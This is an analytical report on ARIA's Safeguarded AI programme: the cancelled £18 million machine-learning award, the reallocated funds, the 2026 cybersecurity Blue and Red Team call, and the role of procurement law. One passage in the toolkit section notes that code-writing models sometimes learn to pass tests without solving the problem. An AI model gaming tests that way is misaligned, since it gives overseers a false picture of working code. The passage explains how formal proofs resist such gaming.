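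In June ARIA said it had funded "a handful of teams" in phase one. It did not name them in the phase-two call or on its page of archived calls. The Manufacturing Technology Centre's three-month agreement of July 2025, listed in ARIA's quarterly lists, might be one of these awards. The timing is about right, but ARIA recorded the agreement as a contract and had promised phase-one teams grants.

### What a full proposal required

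ARIA allowed up to ten pages for the technical questions in phase two and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Applicants had to choose a legal form and explain how they would stop anyone from later turning the non-profit into a business or selling its inventions to one. They also had to describe how the board would choose and replace its members, what incentives staff would face, and how the organisation could get enough computing power without becoming dependent on the supplier.

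Each team needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million, a fifth of ARIA's contribution, to be paid if the team won. ARIA also preferred to see evidence, such as a signed letter, that the people a team hoped to hire had agreed to join if it won. A serious applicant had to ask donors and researchers to commit to an organisation that would probably never exist, since only one team could win.

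ARIA judged the proposals on four criteria: the team's ability to do the research, its ability to build a suitable organisation around the research, its motivation and knowledge of the problem, and the benefit to the UK. It warned in April that it had a high bar and might fund nobody.

The selection process differed slightly from ARIA's standard one. ARIA could reject a proposal before full review if the Programme Director and a technical member of staff independently judged its quality too low. In phase two, the director and the internal and external reviewers would interview the shortlisted teams. External reviewers could attend the final selection meeting and correct the director if he misrepresented their views.

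These additions were useful for such a large award, but phase two required only two reviewers besides the director, compared with three in phase one. ARIA said technical reviewers would assess only the technical parts of a proposal, although it planned to discuss governance with them later. It did not require anyone with expertise in charity law or corporate governance to review the organisational plans, which could take up most of the proposal.

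### The decision to stop

davidad described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview that the agency published on 28 November. He was talking to Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer. He mentioned that ARIA would more likely than not select no team for phase two. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" davidad had not realised that this was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. They called Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, who approved.

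ARIA did not give the date of these conversations. davidad's remark about the deadline suggests that they took place around 1 October, probably shortly before it. ARIA had meant to tell applicants the result on 17 November or in December, and may have told them about the cancellation at any time after the decision. The date matters to the applicants because a team that heard in November had probably kept its donors and future staff waiting for weeks, and could have stopped work sooner if it had heard in late September.

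The people who cancelled the award were largely those who would have chosen the winner. davidad and Gur could instead have rejected every proposal in December, but they would then have had external reviewers' views. davidad did not mention consulting any external reviewers about the cancellation.

### The forecast behind it

davidad's reason was that AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Each frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had predicted. He also cited METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Its results had exceeded his expectations for the last four or five models in a row. He now expected many of the capabilities that TA2 (machine learning) was meant to develop to "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much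 less valuable.

This was a reasonable forecast, especially for the parts of the work that resemble programming. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. A model that can do this should also be much better at writing formal models and searching for proofs. It is less clear that general progress would produce the fourth objective, a trained controller with a safe backup. Davidad did not specify which capabilities he had in mind.

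The forecast also weakened the case for a secretive non-profit. ARIA had wanted careful governance because the organisation would hold unusual and dangerous capabilities. If anyone could soon get similar capabilities from a commercial model, guarding one organisation's version would protect very little.

ARIA had anticipated this problem. From April it asked applicants to predict how their measures of progress would improve over two years, taking account of general improvements in AI and assuming no slowdown. A good answer would have shown what a dedicated team could add. ARIA cancelled the award before it could compare the answers, although its meetings with the phase-one teams may have given it a good idea of what they would be.

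The long selection process contributed to the problem. ARIA first asked for expressions of interest in August 2024, and the winner would have started a two-year project about 17 months later, in early 2026. A plan to improve on frontier models can easily go out of date in that time. ARIA might have avoided this by giving a small team money in 2024 and enlarging the grant as the team made progress, but would then have had much less assurance about governance.

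### A new role for the toolkit

After the cancellation, ARIA widened TA1. It had designed TA1's tools mainly for controlling physical systems such as power grids. Now it also wanted them to verify software and hardware, and to let people audit groups of AI agents working together. davidad's first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Power grids and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for many of these connections but now use the internet.

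davidad still expected machine learning to be important, but he wanted AI companies to do it. ARIA would publish the toolkit as open source, and the companies could use it to train their models. Developers often train a model to write code by rewarding it when the code passes a set of tests, and models sometimes learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. A program that checks proofs is much harder to fool in this way, because the model has to prove that its code is correct in every case. Better models would then make the toolkit more useful.

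ARIA had therefore gone from planning a secure organisation that would guard its methods to hoping that the largest AI companies would adopt its tools. The new plan is cheaper and could reach far more people. But it depends on companies that have no obligation to ARIA, and the public has no say in how those companies use what their models learn.

The cancellation also left gaps in the rest of the programme. The new organisation was supposed to approve the requirements for the TA1.2 and TA1.3 software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in August or September 2027. Ammann writes in her thesis that ARIA is still trying to work out who will maintain the toolkit after the programme.

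### Where the £18 million went

Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18 million to TA1. The earlier TA1 calls had offered £21.1 million in total, so the move would have almost doubled the money for tools and theory.

ARIA does not appear to have held a new competition for this money. Its page of archived calls includes the original TA1 calls but no later one. ARIA could have held one, as it planned to do for its climate programme Forecasting Tipping Points. Its published funding plans list a second call for that programme, to be awarded by competition, to "pivot funding" of £13.45 million (ARIA, 2026).

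ARIA instead enlarged existing agreements in Safeguarded AI. Its amendments for April to June 2026 include five large increases for teams in the programme or the related opportunity seeds.

| Recipient | Original work | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| HASH | Probably an applications pilot | £5.69m |
| Galois | Opportunity seed | £3.21m |
| Ink & Switch | Tools | £1.71m |
| University of Birmingham | Applications pilot | £0.89m |
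| Topos Research UK | Theory | £0.85m |

These increases total £12.35 million. Only the £2.56 million for Ink & Switch and Topos clearly belongs to TA1. The money for Galois may also belong there, since the company specialises in formal verification, as may the money for HASH, which is one of the tools teams as well as a likely applications team. ARIA may have made other awards from the £18 million in other quarters, as amendments or to new recipients.

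However, TA1 probably did not receive the full £18 million on top of its earlier budget. ARIA awarded about £25.6 million through the four calls of 2024 and early 2025, and later committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Another £18 million for TA1 would bring the total to about £65.6 million, but ARIA still gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Counting the five increases instead of the £18 million gives a total of about £60 million, which is much closer. Most likely, ARIA spent part of the £18 million on something other than TA1, perhaps the cybersecurity projects. It could also have raised the programme's budget without changing the published figure.

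### The end of TA3's second phase

When ARIA opened the calls for TA2 (machine learning) in 2025, it still expected to choose the fields for TA3's second phase in July 2026. In early 2026 it decided not to hold the competition for that phase.

ARIA had wanted TA3 to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a system that checks its output, which would be much less risky than letting anyone chat with it. The plan assumed that developers might hold back models that could be used for serious harm. ARIA concluded that events had disproved that assumption, and that cybersecurity was now the most urgent use for its tools.

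The existing pilots continued to their planned end dates. ARIA said it was considering extensions for a small number of teams that had made exceptional progress, and would contact them directly. HASH and Birmingham, the two apparent pilots with large increases, received £6.58 million between them, about four-fifths of the roughly £8 million the competition would have offered. Other pilot teams, and newcomers who had been waiting for the second phase, could not compete for that money.

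Extending the best pilots was quicker than running another competition, and ARIA had already watched these teams work for about a year. But ARIA did not publish its criteria for exceptional progress, so outsiders cannot tell whether HASH received extra money for being the strongest of nine teams or for doing the work that best suited ARIA's new plans.

### Benefits and costs of a quick decision

If davidad was right about frontier models, the decision saved ARIA from a serious mistake. Once ARIA had signed the grant, a new organisation would have hired staff, rented offices and accepted other donors' money. ARIA could have ended the grant with 60 days' notice, but that would have meant closing an organisation it had asked people to create, which institutions usually find reasons not to do.

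By cancelling the competition before it finished, ARIA spared its reviewers and shortlisted applicants two months of reading and interviews that would probably have been wasted. Many public funders would have found it easier to let the competition run and then reject everyone, or to fund the best proposal because the money was in the budget.

But the decision came too late to save applicants much work. By late September, a serious team would have written most of its 50 pages and found its £3.6 million. ARIA had paid the phase-one teams for this work, but the others had to pay for it themselves. As a rough illustration, if five unfunded teams each did as much work as a phase-one team with a £200,000 grant, they would have spent £1 million in total. ARIA has not published the number of applicants, so the true cost could be far lower or somewhat higher.

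ARIA could have spared the phase-two applicants by stopping in June, before it opened phase two. Some of the evidence that changed davidad's mind was already available then, since he was looking back over 12 months of new models. A trend is easier to see after four or five surprises than after two or three, so this may be asking for too much foresight. But ARIA could at least have warned applicants in the phase-two call that it might cancel the whole area if frontier models kept improving. Its April warning covered only the risk that none of the teams would be good enough.

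The cancellation could also discourage applications to later calls, because applicants will now consider the chance that ARIA changes its mind as well as the chance of losing. This should make little difference to someone writing a four-page proposal, but it could deter a team from asking donors for millions of pounds, or a senior researcher from promising to leave a job. ARIA would need those people if it ever tried to found an organisation again.

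ARIA was probably right to cancel the award, even at that late stage. Applicants' work was lost unless they could use it elsewhere, and spending £18 million on a project its own director no longer believed in would not have recovered it. ARIA could have reduced the harm by paying unfunded finalists something for their proposals, and by publishing the reasons and date as soon as it made the decision.

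Applicants seem to have made few public complaints, but this does not mean they were satisfied. Many work in a small field where ARIA is a major funder, so a team hoping for a later grant has good reason to keep quiet. ARIA's main public explanation was davidad's interview, in which he thanked the agency for letting directors change course "before the picture is complete" but did not discuss what applicants had lost because of the change.

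### Whether procurement law would have prevented it

Procurement law would not have stopped ARIA from cancelling the competition. The £18 million was to be a grant for research that the recipient would propose and largely control, and the law would not have covered such a grant even if an ordinary public body had awarded it.

Even an ordinary public buyer can end a competition without awarding a contract. Section 55 of the Procurement Act 2023 requires a buyer that has advertised a contract and decides not to award it to publish a termination notice as soon as reasonably practicable. The buyer does not normally have to pay bidders for their wasted work. A bidder might have a claim if the buyer had already broken the rules or cancelled in bad faith to keep the contract from a particular company. A change in technology that makes the purchase less useful is an ordinary reason to cancel.

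The main practical difference would have been the notice, which would have made the cancellation date public online. ARIA could publish similar notices for its grant competitions and still be just as free to stop them.

Procurement law might have had more effect on what ARIA did with the money afterwards. The 2023 Act limits how far a buyer can change a contract it covers without a new competition. For example, a buyer that needs extra services from the same supplier generally cannot raise the contract's value by more than half on that ground. ARIA raised HASH's contract to about eight times its original value and Galois's to about 19 times. An ordinary public body could have made increases that large only if the contracts were exempt, as research contracts often are.

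## 2026: The cybersecurity call, with grants for builders and a service contract for testers

ARIA published a £20 million call on 20 May 2026 for secure software that comes with mathematical proofs. It planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams" to build the software and to hire one "Red Team" under a service contract to attack it. The Blue Teams would choose a new target every eight weeks with ARIA's approval, so most of their work would be undefined when they signed. By mid-November, ARIA had not named any of the teams it had chosen.

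### The claim ARIA wanted to test

When Ammann became Programme Director in April, ARIA expected the programme to apply its tools first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. Her call in May covered only software. Ammann argued that AI was making software much cheaper to attack. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. Defenders have to secure every way into a system because an attacker needs only one.

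Ammann thinks proofs could reverse this advantage for attacks that work purely by sending data to a machine. Such an attack needs an input that makes the software do something its designers did not intend. If the specification is right, and a proof shows that no input can make the software violate it, then no such input exists. The argument does not apply to tricking an employee into revealing a password or tampering with a supplier's product. Ammann puts purely technical attacks at 30–40% of the global cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost.

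The obstacle is the labour that proofs require. Verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf AI models, given only a specification, wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust code) and 27% in Lean. These tasks are far smaller than a real network server, so the results don't establish whether AI can verify one, which is what ARIA wanted the Blue Teams to find out.

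### Two tracks

| | Blue Teams (Track 1) | Red Team (Track 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| Funding | About £2.5m to £3.5m each | About £2m to £3m |
| Job | Build security-critical software and prove that it meets its specification | Attack every Blue Team's system in each cycle and report the results |
| Proposal | Up to 5 pages | Up to 3 pages |
| Agreement | R&D funding agreement | Service contract |

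ARIA could not afford the top of every range. Six Blue Teams at £3.5 million each and a Red Team at £3 million would cost £24 million, so six Blue Teams would have to average about £3 million or less.

ARIA expected a Blue Team to spend most of its money on two to four highly skilled people and their computing. It estimated that teams would budget up to £200,000 for computing in an average cycle, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles, which is about half of a typical award.

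An organisation could apply to both tracks but could not win both, because ARIA wanted the attackers to be independent of the builders.

### Short proposals and two sets of criteria

Applicants had six weeks, until 1 July, to submit a single full proposal. ARIA did not ask for a concept paper first. Budgets and other administrative answers did not count towards the page limits.

For its first target, a Blue Team had to describe in detail the component, the attacks it should withstand, the exact properties the team would prove, and every assumption the proof would rely on. The team also had to explain how it would use AI throughout the work and how it would check that the specification captured what matters in practice. Later targets needed much less detail. Ammann wanted "a credible direction of travel, not a fixed multi-cycle plan".

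ARIA listed six criteria for Blue Teams.

- The target is worth securing, because a proof would remove whole classes of attack at an important point.
- The team has defined its first target precisely, with realistic costs and timing.
- AI makes possible work that people could not manage alone.
- The team has considered ethical and legal risks, and is honest about the limits of its proofs.
- The team has the skill and motivation to keep choosing ambitious targets.
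- The project benefits the UK.

Ammann called the team's quality and ambition "the central assets we are investing in", because the targets would change. ARIA ruled out proposals for tools alone and for research prototypes that nobody planned to deploy.

ARIA's criteria for choosing the Red Team were applicants' method, ability to work at the required pace, record of comparable work, handling of risks, motivation and "commercial terms". Ammann explained "commercial terms" as alignment with ARIA's values and mission, and preferred a partner to a "transactional vendor". Applicants had to submit a budget, but price was not among the criteria. ARIA did not want a conventional penetration-testing firm, which companies hire to break into their systems, unless the firm could engage seriously with formal methods.

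### The eight-week cycle

Each cycle has three stages.

1. For six weeks, the Blue Teams build a system or component and verify it against a specification. The Red Team can view their work throughout and prepares its attacks.
2. In the seventh week, the Red Team tries to break every system. It reports what it attempted and what happened, and provides enough material for others to reproduce any successful attack.
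3. In the eighth week, each Blue Team studies its report, considers how to work better and proposes its next target. ARIA has to approve the target before the next cycle starts.

There are 65 weeks between 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027, when the projects are due to finish. That is enough for eight cycles in theory, but ARIA also planned short breaks, a workshop after the third cycle and a final reporting period, so seven is more likely.

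ARIA chose short cycles because it expected AI to improve quickly during the projects. A target that looked ambitious in September 2026 might be easy by the following summer. Under a fixed plan, new models could have overtaken the projects, as they overtook the TA2 (machine learning) research before it began.

The timetable is demanding for the Red Team, which has to attack all the systems in the same week. ARIA told applicants to expect three to five Blue Teams at a time. Five teams over seven cycles would mean 35 tests, and the Red Team would receive between £57,000 and £86,000 per test, including the six weeks of preparation.

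A system that survives one week of attack may still have serious flaws, since bugs in widely used software can go unnoticed for years. The proof is much stronger evidence than surviving the attack, but only about the behaviour it covers. The Red Team is most useful for finding problems that a proof cannot detect, such as a specification that omits a realistic attack or a false assumption about the computer the software runs on.

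### An example target: the SSH server

One of the six example targets in Ammann's call is software for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Almost all server infrastructure depends on it. Some bugs in an SSH server can let an attacker take complete control of a machine without a password, and the same bug may exist on millions of others.

The example has three levels of ambition. At minimum, a team would verify the code that reads incoming messages, sets up the encrypted connection and checks who is logging in. The next level adds the code that lets one connection carry several activities at once, such as a command line and a file transfer. The most ambitious version is a complete server that administrators could install in place of their existing one.

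The central property is that nobody gets a session without proving that they are an authorised user, whatever data they send and whatever else the server is doing. The team would assume, rather than prove, that the encryption algorithms and the operating system are correct, and could reuse encryption code that others had already verified.

Suppose a team aims for the minimum version in its first cycle. Its proof is valid, but the specification doesn't mention what happens if the login time limit expires while the server is still processing a message. The Red Team finds it can crash the server by sending a message at exactly that moment. In the eighth week, the team has to decide whether to repair the specification or move on to the second level, and ARIA has to agree. If better AI models have appeared by then, the team might do both in the next cycle, or attempt the complete server sooner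 than planned.

### Signing before anyone has defined the work

When this team signs its agreement, it knows its first target and has only a rough idea of the other six. Under ARIA's standard grant conditions, a recipient can spend the money only on the project activities in the agreement and cannot change those activities without ARIA's written consent.

ARIA could deal with this by describing the activities broadly, as building and verifying components that the two sides choose in each cycle. A new target would then need ARIA's approval but no change to the agreement. Or ARIA could name the first target and sign a formal variation for each later one, which would mean 30 variations for five teams over seven cycles. The first way would be much easier, but ARIA has not published a Blue Team's agreement that would show which it chose.

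The budget is easier to settle in advance than the targets, because most of the money pays for the same few people and their computing, and the total doesn't depend heavily on what they verify. ARIA and the team agree the budget before signing, with costs for each month. ARIA is in effect funding a team for about a year and deciding along the way what it should work on. A grant that reimburses actual costs suits this arrangement, because setting a fixed price for each finished component would require estimating how hard a proof is before anyone has attempted it.

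The arrangement gives ARIA a lot of influence. A team can propose targets but cannot start on one that ARIA rejects, and under the standard conditions it cannot unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA requests. An SSH team could reasonably refuse to verify a web browser, but it is less clear whether it could refuse a related protocol that it finds uninteresting. If ARIA and the team cannot agree, either can end a standard grant with 60 days' notice, which is about the length of one cycle.

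Changing targets during a project also makes it harder to judge whether the project succeeded. A team that fails to verify the complete server can choose an easier target, and by the end people may have forgotten the original goal. The specifications and the Red Team's reports should provide a record of each cycle. Ammann wanted the reports to be clear enough to serve as "a credible external record", although ARIA did not commit to publishing them.

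### Why the Red Team gets a service contract

Ammann explained the difference by saying that ARIA expected the Red Team to provide a service rather than carry out research and development. The Red Team can deliver a report in every cycle whether or not it finds a flaw, so ARIA can tie payments to deliverables and acceptance criteria.

ARIA left the acceptance criteria for the contract, and they will strongly affect the Red Team's incentives. Paying for each successful attack would lead the team to concentrate on the weakest systems and on trivial bugs, while accepting any report of the right length would give it little financial reason to try hard. ARIA probably has to judge how thorough each attack was, which requires expertise of its own.

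The line between the tracks is less clear than the two kinds of agreement suggest. Some of the Red Team's work resembles research, because attacking formally verified software with AI is new and the team also has to advise ARIA on evaluation design. Some Blue Teams may sign contracts rather than grants. ARIA's R&D terms include a research contract for companies doing more mature work, and a company building production-grade software could well qualify.

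A service contract also gives ARIA more power to protect the Red Team's independence. The Red Team will see every Blue Team's unfinished code, which could be valuable to a competitor. ARIA's standard service terms require a supplier to report any conflict of interest, including one that an outsider might reasonably perceive. If the conflict can't be managed, ARIA can end the contract with 30 days' notice. It can end the contract immediately if the supplier changes hands, such as when a company with a Blue Team buys it.

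The same terms set an initial period of two months, which ARIA can extend repeatedly up to a suggested total of 24 months. If ARIA kept this clause, it could renew the Red Team roughly one cycle at a time. But the template dates from 2024 and its terms are negotiable, and Ammann described an engagement lasting until November 2027. A Red Team that had to hire specialists would probably ask for a longer commitment.

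### Who owns the software and the proofs

Blue Teams own the systems they build and any tools they develop. They must publish all their specifications and proofs, because Ammann wants outsiders to be able to inspect what a team claims to have proved and the evidence for it. These rules are less open than those of TA1, whose teams publish their work under open licences. ARIA wanted companies to adopt the Blue Teams' systems, and a team may find it easier to attract investors or customers if it can sell what it has built.

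Publishing a proof while keeping the software private may be difficult. In some verification tools, including Dafny and Verus, programmers write much of the proof inside the code. Even a proof in a separate file refers to the code or to a mathematical description of it. Outsiders who have the proof but not the code may be able to check the mathematics, but not whether the proof describes the product on sale. ARIA did not explain how it would handle this, and teams may end up publishing more of their code than the ownership rule implies.

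If a team has not taken steps towards selling or deploying a verified system within 12 months of finishing the project, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else. It may instead require the team to release the system as open source or license it on permissive terms. ARIA does not have these powers under the standard grant.

This rule could prevent a useful system from disappearing when its authors move on. But "steps toward" deployment is a weak requirement, which a team might meet by talking to a few customers. The 12 months also run from the end of the whole project rather than from the completion of each system, so a system finished in October 2026 could sit unused until November 2028 before ARIA could act. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so after that someone at ARIA would still have to keep track of what the teams had done.

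ARIA also promised introductions to operators of critical infrastructure and advice on starting companies, and said it might give extra money to a team whose system was ready for wider use. This help may do more for adoption than the threat of losing the rights, because a verified SSH server is of little use unless administrators trust it enough to replace software they already know.

### From monthly to quarterly reviews

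ARIA originally planned to keep the call open after the July deadline and review new Blue Team applications about once a month. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised this in May. Ammann's call gave two closing dates for the later applications, the end of 2026 in its summary and early 2027 in its timetable. New teams would join the cycles as soon as they could.

In September ARIA switched to quarterly batches. The first opened on 4 September and closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA was to review the proposals in November and inform applicants on 30 November. Later proposals would go into the next batch. ARIA expected to fund only a small number of teams this way, and reserved the right to fund none in a given quarter, to pause the call, or to close it early.

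ARIA does not appear to have explained the change. Quarterly batches are easier to run, since ARIA has to find several reviewers for each full proposal. They also let the director compare several proposals at once. Scaling Trust, the other programme in the same opportunity space, uses quarterly batches too, so ARIA may have wanted both to work the same way.

A team that applied in the first week of September had to wait almost three months for an answer, compared with perhaps one or two under the original plan. The delay matters because every project has to end in November 2027. ARIA said in May that projects would last at least ten months, so they would have to start by around the beginning of February 2027.

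A team notified on 30 November could sign within four weeks and start in January, with time for about five cycles. As of 18 November, ARIA had not set dates for the second batch. If that batch closes at the end of January and ARIA takes another month to review it, the winners could not start until about April, leaving them eight months, or four cycles. ARIA would then have to accept shorter projects than it planned or extend them beyond the programme's end date.

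### Outcome by December 2026

ARIA planned to inform the first applicants by 31 July and start work on 1 September. Its call gave two targets for signing agreements, four weeks after notification and six weeks after, which would have been 28 August and 11 September. The later date fell after the first cycle was due to begin.

There is some evidence that ARIA chose teams from this round. As of 18 November, ARIA was promising on its funding page to announce "the successful Creators in the coming months". It had also stopped looking for a Red Team. By 24 September, its *Funded projects* advertised rolling funding only for Blue Teams, which suggests that ARIA had found a Red Team or at least a suitable candidate.

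ARIA's commitment of £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects supports the same conclusion. The average of £2.75 million is within the range for either track. If one of the eight is the Red Team, ARIA has chosen seven Blue Teams, one more than its maximum and two more than it told the Red Team's applicants to expect at any one time. The total is also £2 million above the budget for the whole call. Yet on 24 November ARIA's *Funding* still described a £20 million call for three to six Blue Teams and invited more applications. Either ARIA had not updated the description, or it was willing to spend considerably more than it had advertised.

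As of early December 2026, ARIA does not appear to have named the Red Team or any Blue Team, four months after it was due to tell applicants the result. It has not announced whether work began on 1 September. If work did begin then, the Red Team would have delivered its first reports in October, and the Blue Teams would now be finishing their second systems. ARIA was also due to answer the teams in the first quarterly batch on 30 November, but it has not announced any awards from that batch.

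## What the procurement exclusion has done for speed and for the choice of teams

ARIA plans to decide on research proposals much faster than the research councils do. Its exclusion from procurement law explains little of the difference, because that law would not have covered most of what Safeguarded AI funds. The main exception is the Red Team contract, on which the exclusion probably saved about two weeks. ARIA's choice of teams depends more on its Programme Directors' discretion, its preference for work done in the UK, and the small number of people who do this kind of research than on the exclusion.

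### How long each call took

The table gives the number of days between the stages of each call. The planned figures come from dates ARIA published in advance. The actual figures come from its lists of signed agreements. They count from the day ARIA planned to tell applicants the result, because it hasn't published the day it told them. A dash marks a call without a known start date.

| Call | Planned: opening to deadline | Planned: deadline to result | Planned: result to project start | Actual: planned result date to signed agreement |
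|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 (theory) | 47 | 43 | – | 42 for one of the first grants |
| TA3 (applications), phase one | 56 | 47 | About 44 | 59 to 100 |
| TA1.4 (socio-technical integration) | 79 | 40 | – | 43 to 87 |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 (tools) | 57 | 28 | – | 51 to 120 |
| TA2 (machine learning), phase one | 28 | 30 | 2 to 31 | 41 and 49 for two probable awards |
| TA2 (machine learning), phase two | 98 | 47 or more | Early 2026 | Cancelled |
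| Cybersecurity, first round | 42 | 30 | 32 | Not published |
| Cybersecurity, first quarterly batch | 57 | 30 | 1 to 31 | Not published |

ARIA planned to work faster in 2026 than in 2024. Applicants for the 2024 applications call had 56 days to apply and were due to hear the result 47 days later. The 2026 cybersecurity call allowed 42 days for applications, 30 for choosing the teams and 32 for getting them started. Its two targets for signing agreements were four weeks and six weeks.

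Signing has taken longer than either target. ARIA recorded 21 full agreements from its three calls, which covered applications, socio-technical research and tools. It signed none of them within six weeks of the planned result date, and the median time from that date was 72 days. In each call, the last recorded agreement came between 203 and 206 days after the call opened. ARIA may have told some applicants their results late, in which case these figures overstate how long the signing itself took. In June 2025, exactly six weeks after the planned result date, ARIA gave HASH a one-month letter of intent worth £44,099, apparently so that HASH could start before its full contract was ready.

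Contracts don't seem to have taken longer to sign than grants. In the applications call, the median time to signing was 77 days for three companies with contracts and 76 days for five university grants, but these samples are too small to prove much.

Across ARIA, the time between opening a call and starting projects varies a lot. In autumn 2025, the agency expected this to take about eight months for two large biology programmes and about three months for a set of opportunity seeds in climate and weather research. The procurement exclusion applies equally to all of these, so it cannot explain the difference.

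### The comparison with UKRI

UKRI took a median of 195 days in 2025–26 to process applications for research that scientists had proposed themselves, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. It now aims for 90 days. ARIA's Safeguarded AI calls, apart from the cancelled £18 million award, allowed 28 to 47 days from deadline to result. Even the last tools team had a signed agreement 148 days after the deadline.

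The comparison is rough. UKRI's figure is a median across many kinds of grant rather than the timetable of a single call, and it may cover a slightly different part of the process. UKRI also receives about 16,000 applications a year. Still, ARIA planned to make decisions at least four times as fast as UKRI's median, and differences in measurement are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

But procurement law does not cover UKRI's grants either, so the law cannot be what slows UKRI down. Its size, its reviewers and its committees are more likely causes. ARIA's speed with grants is therefore not evidence that the exclusion works, even though ministers presented speed as one of its benefits.

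### Which awards the law would have covered

What the exclusion changed depends on how the law would have treated each award if an ordinary public body had made it. The table covers awards from the programme's calls and the other awards in ARIA's available lists. It leaves out later increases and opportunity seeds.

| Award | Value | Would procurement law have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory projects | Up to £3.5m at first | Almost certainly not, because these were mostly or entirely grants |
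| Applications pilots: five grants and three contracts | £4.03m | No for the grants; probably not for the contracts |
| Socio-technical research: four grants and two contracts | £3.07m | No for the grants; probably not for the contracts |
| Tools: one grant, six contracts and a letter of intent | £14.20m | No for the grant; probably not for the rest |
| Planning for TA2 (machine learning): two probable awards | £0.21m | No; one is a grant and the other is below the threshold |
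| Zeroth Research, Edinburgh and Timaeus | £1.46m | No, because these are grants |
| Metaculus, a forecasting company | £0.50m | Depends on what ARIA wanted the work for |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, without competition | £0.09m | No, because it is below the threshold |
| Blue Teams | £2.5m to £3.5m each | No for grants; probably not for research contracts |
| Red Team | £2m to £3m | Almost certainly |

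The contracts need the most explanation, because companies and non-profits received about £16 million through them. The four calls of 2024 and early 2025 all opened before the Procurement Act 2023 came into force, the tools call by 13 days. An ordinary public body would have had to follow the older regulations, which did not cover research services that also benefited others. ARIA was not the only one to benefit in either case, since the tools teams had to publish their work and the applications teams could keep theirs. A lawyer might still have questioned whether some of the software development counted as research.

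The Blue Teams come under the newer Act, whose exemption does not cover commercial production. ARIA wants "production-grade" software from them, so a public body without ARIA's exclusion that used research contracts would have needed legal advice about where development ends and production begins. It could have avoided the question by giving grants instead.

Ordinary public bodies use the research exemption for AI. Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* reproduces a notice for up to eight identical contracts for AI tutoring tools, which the buyer treated as exempt research and development. The notice gives a value of £2.4 million and names Medly AI as a supplier. The buyer advertised the opportunity first, as ARIA usually does.

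The exclusion still saves ARIA from checking whether each contract is exempt and defending its answer in court. That might save a few days of legal work per contract, and more at a cautious organisation, where staff would otherwise follow the full procedure whenever they were unsure. The saving would not be enough to cut a 195-day process to 40 days.

### The Red Team contract under ordinary rules

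Ammann described the Red Team's work as a service. An ordinary public body that did the same would find it hard to claim the research exemption, and the contract, at £2 million to £3 million, is far above the procurement threshold for services.

An ordinary body would therefore have had to follow the 2023 Act. The extra days in the table are rough estimates, except where the Act sets a period.

| Step | What the Act requires | What ARIA planned | Likely extra days |
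|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Assess conflicts of interest; set criteria and state their relative importance | Criteria without weights | 0 to 14 |
| Tender notice | At least 25 days to bid, if bidders submit electronically and receive all the documents at the start | 42 days | 0 |
| Assessment | No minimum period | 30 days, including time to notify applicants | 0 |
| Assessment summaries | Explain to each assessed bidder how its tender and the winning one did against the criteria | No equivalent duty | 2 to 5 |
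| Award notice and standstill | Publish the decision, then wait at least eight working days before signing | No waiting period | 0 to 13 |
| Contract details notice | Publish within 30 days of signing | No equivalent duty | 0 |

The exclusion saved between two and 32 days in total, and about two weeks seems most likely. It saved no time while applicants were writing their proposals, because ARIA gave them 17 days more than the legal minimum.

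How much the waiting period delays signing depends on when it starts. If ARIA had published its decision on 31 July, the eight working days would have run while it carried out due diligence, and it could have signed in mid-August. But it also wanted to negotiate the Red Team's terms. If it had finished negotiating on 28 August and only then published its decision, it could not have signed until about 10 September, after the first cycle was due to begin.

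Shortlisting or a legal challenge could have made the process longer. An ordinary buyer shortlisting bidders before inviting tenders would have had to allow at least 25 more days for that round, although ARIA chose to have only one round. A losing bidder could also have blocked the contract by going to court during the waiting period. Such a challenge is unlikely for any given contract but could take months, a long delay for a 15-month project.

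Lord Callanan had warned that an open tender could take two to three months. Although ARIA is exempt from procurement law, it still allowed 72 days to choose the Red Team, because a fair competition takes time.

The exclusion saves much more time when ARIA skips the competition. In March 2026 ARIA awarded two contracts worth £5.5 million directly to Callosum and AI Sequrity under another programme, Scaling Compute. It listed both as research and development, so an ordinary public body might also have been able to award them directly. In a clearer case, ARIA directly hired a technical consultant in May 2026 to help develop a programme on robot locomotion, for £159,000 over seven months. An ordinary department would probably have had to hold a competition or use an existing framework. Safeguarded AI has made little use of this freedom, and its one known direct award was too small for the law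 to have required a full tender.

For the Red Team, the exclusion may have affected the choice of team more than the speed. Under the Act, award criteria must be clear, measurable, specific and related to the contract. ARIA's criteria include genuine motivation and alignment with its culture and values. A buyer bound by the Act would have had to turn these into something it could score, such as how much time named experts would spend on the work. ARIA can decide that one team is more motivated than another. This could help it avoid a firm that writes good tenders and then sends junior staff, but it also gives a losing firm few grounds to contest the decision.

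### Other reasons ARIA is quick

ARIA needs fewer approvals from government than most public bodies. Before a public programme spends a large sum, officials normally write a business case setting out its purpose, costs and alternatives, which the sponsoring department or the Treasury must approve. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement*, the Treasury had to clear only one business case for all the multi-year funding announced in 2020, rather than one for each programme or call.

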